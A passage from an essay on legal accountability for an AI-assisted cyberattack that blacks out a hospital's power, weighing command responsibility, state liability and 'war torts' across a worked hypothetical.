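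When the ICC Office of the Prosecutor published its draft policy on cyber-enabled crimes in March 2025, the court's judges had not yet dealt with such crimes in detail. The draft noted that the court can hear only sufficiently grave cases, which often involve serious harm to large numbers of people. One blackout that killed six or 11 people might not qualify unless it was part of a larger campaign. According to a note from the American Society of International Law, the final policy recognises a need to understand how autonomous AI affects responsibility, so the office evidently considers the question unsettled.

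### Commanders who should have known

Commanders face a lower standard of knowledge. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander can be responsible for crimes by forces under the commander's effective control. This applies if the commander knew or should have known that the forces were committing or about to commit the crimes, and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress them or to report them for investigation. "Should have known" amounts to negligence, because it can cover a commander who never asked.

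Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, propose treating an autonomous cyber weapon as the commander's subordinate because, like a soldier, it makes some decisions itself but works within a system of command. They accept that control weakens when the weapon acts too fast or operates in a closed network, as Stuxnet did. They also wouldn't expect a commander to predict everything a learning system might do. But they argue that a reasonable commander wouldn't deploy a weapon somewhere without control over it, a reliable prediction of its behaviour, or proper tests.

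On this view, the commander's duty continues after release. The commander must question the weapon's reports, install available upgrades that reduce civilian harm, and switch off the weapon if it is about to take an action that would be a crime. If the weapon is in a closed network and nobody can reach it, the commander may have to warn the enemy about it. For State A, that warning would mean giving up the operation to protect the patients, which few commanders would do voluntarily.

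Buchan and Tsagourias also discuss a delay like the one in the substation. One commander places a logic bomb, code that waits for a set condition, and another takes over before it goes off. They think a new commander who learns about the code and knows it will result in a crime must take all necessary and reasonable steps to stop it. International tribunals have refused to hold commanders responsible for crimes that subordinates committed before the commanders took over. Whether that would help State A's new commander depends on when the attack begins. If it began in April, when somebody set the date, the new commander could argue that the crime was already complete.

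*A Weapon is No Subordinate* argues against applying command responsibility to weapons, because the doctrine depends on a relationship between people and controlling a weapon is a different kind of control. The doctrine also requires a subordinate whom a court could punish and who has committed a complete crime, including its mental element. Buchan and Tsagourias answer that a commander's duty to act should depend on the harmful act, such as an attack on a civilian network, rather than on whether the subordinate had a guilty mind.

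Their answer is fairly convincing when software directly targets civilians. It is weaker for the substation, because blacking out a command post is a crime only if someone knows that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. If nobody in State A knew this, it is hard to identify a crime that the commander failed to prevent.

### Who knew what in March and in June?

Suppose that State A's general authorised the outage in March and moved to another post in May. An analyst then saw a photograph of a truck taking the hospital's generator away, and filed it. In June the agent reported that the generator worked, on the basis of an old maintenance record, and an officer sent the command. Here is how each person might fare at the ICC if all of them acted honestly:

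| Person | What the person knew | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, before March | A tool for blacking out substations will usually affect hospitals | Not guilty without a shared criminal plan or the purpose of helping a crime |
| General, March | About six expected deaths, with a 10% chance that the backup power fails | Not guilty unless the general considered the deaths clearly excessive |
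| Analyst, May | The good generator was gone | Had no part in launching the attack; might face discipline for not reporting it |
| New commander, from May | Nothing about the generator, although the photograph was on file | Should perhaps have known, but responsible only if a subordinate committed a crime |
| Officer, June | The agent's report that the generator worked | Not guilty, because the officer didn't know |

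Nobody had both the information and a decision to make, so there is probably no one to convict. State responsibility fits this case better. The analyst, the commander and the officer are all part of State A's armed forces, and a tribunal could ask what a reasonable commander would have expected from the information State A held, including the photograph. State A could then be responsible for a disproportionate attack even though each of its officers was innocent.

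Jain recommends this approach for cases in which nobody had a guilty mind, arguing that criminal responsibility may be the wrong tool there and that lawyers should enforce humanitarian law against the warring party instead. This makes sense legally, but State B would need a court with jurisdiction over State A, or enough leverage to make State A pay. Many states accept the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction only for certain treaties or not at all.

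### Paying for harm without finding fault

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed a way to compensate victims when no individual is to blame. In a 2016 article, she argued that an autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, which would leave no one to prosecute. She proposed "war torts", analogous to the law that lets injured people sue for damages, which would make states liable for serious violations of humanitarian law by their autonomous weapons. In a 2022 article, she proposed that states pay for civilian harm in armed conflict even if the attack was lawful.

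One objection to the 2016 version is that states are already responsible for violations by their armed forces, whether or not an individual is guilty. Victims mostly lack a court that will hear them, so the proposal would add little without a new forum. The 2022 version would change more, because it would cover the case in which State A reasonably expected six deaths, 11 people died and nobody broke the law. It also wouldn't give militaries a reason to prefer bombs to software, as a scheme limited to autonomous weapons might.

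Strict liability removes the need to prove what State A knew, but State B would still have to show that State A caused the outage and that the outage caused the deaths. For deaths that can be linked to the outage only statistically, a fund could pay each family in proportion to the chance that the outage killed their relative. If 53 people died over four days when 48 would normally have died, that chance is 5 in 53, or about 9%, for a person chosen at random, so each family could receive 9% of a full award. This would be fairer than paying nobody, but most of the money would go to families whose relatives would have died anyway, and the two sides would still argue over the estimate of five extra deaths.

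Another objection is that a wealthy state might treat the payments as the price of attacking and worry less about the deaths. That risk seems real, though such a state now usually pays nothing for harm from lawful attacks. The greatest obstacle is that the states with the strongest cyber forces would expect the largest bills and so have little reason to agree.

### Does human approval secure accountability?

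Supporters of human control often argue that a person must approve an attack so that somebody can answer for it. Approval does identify a decision-maker and create a record, and it may make people more careful. If the June officer had written down an estimate of 11 deaths and sent the command anyway, prosecutors would have much better evidence of what the officer knew.

A criminal court would probably acquit the officer who trusted the agent's report, as the example from Wilmshurst and colleagues suggests. But State A's superiors, journalists and the families in State B could all still blame the officer, who might lose a career over a generator that nobody had mentioned. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. She argues that after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the loss of Air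 France flight 447 in 2009, blame fell largely on human operators who had only limited control over complex automated systems.

The knowledge requirement also gives people an incentive not to ask questions. An officer who doesn't ask about the generator in June is fairly safe, but asking may reveal something that makes a conviction possible. The "should have known" standard reduces this incentive for commanders, but it doesn't apply to a junior officer who sends a command. A military could correct this by making it a disciplinary offence to approve an outage without a current estimate of civilian harm. That would be fair only if the officer had time to get the estimate and the authority to refuse.

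Investigators could also check whether the officer who approved the outage could have foreseen the harm. They would need a record of what the officer saw, how old the information was, how long the review lasted and what would have happened if the officer had said no. In the substation example, that record would show a ten-minute review of a report based on a document from March. Responsibility would then shift towards the people who set up the operation that way, including the general who authorised it in March without requiring anyone to check the hospital again.
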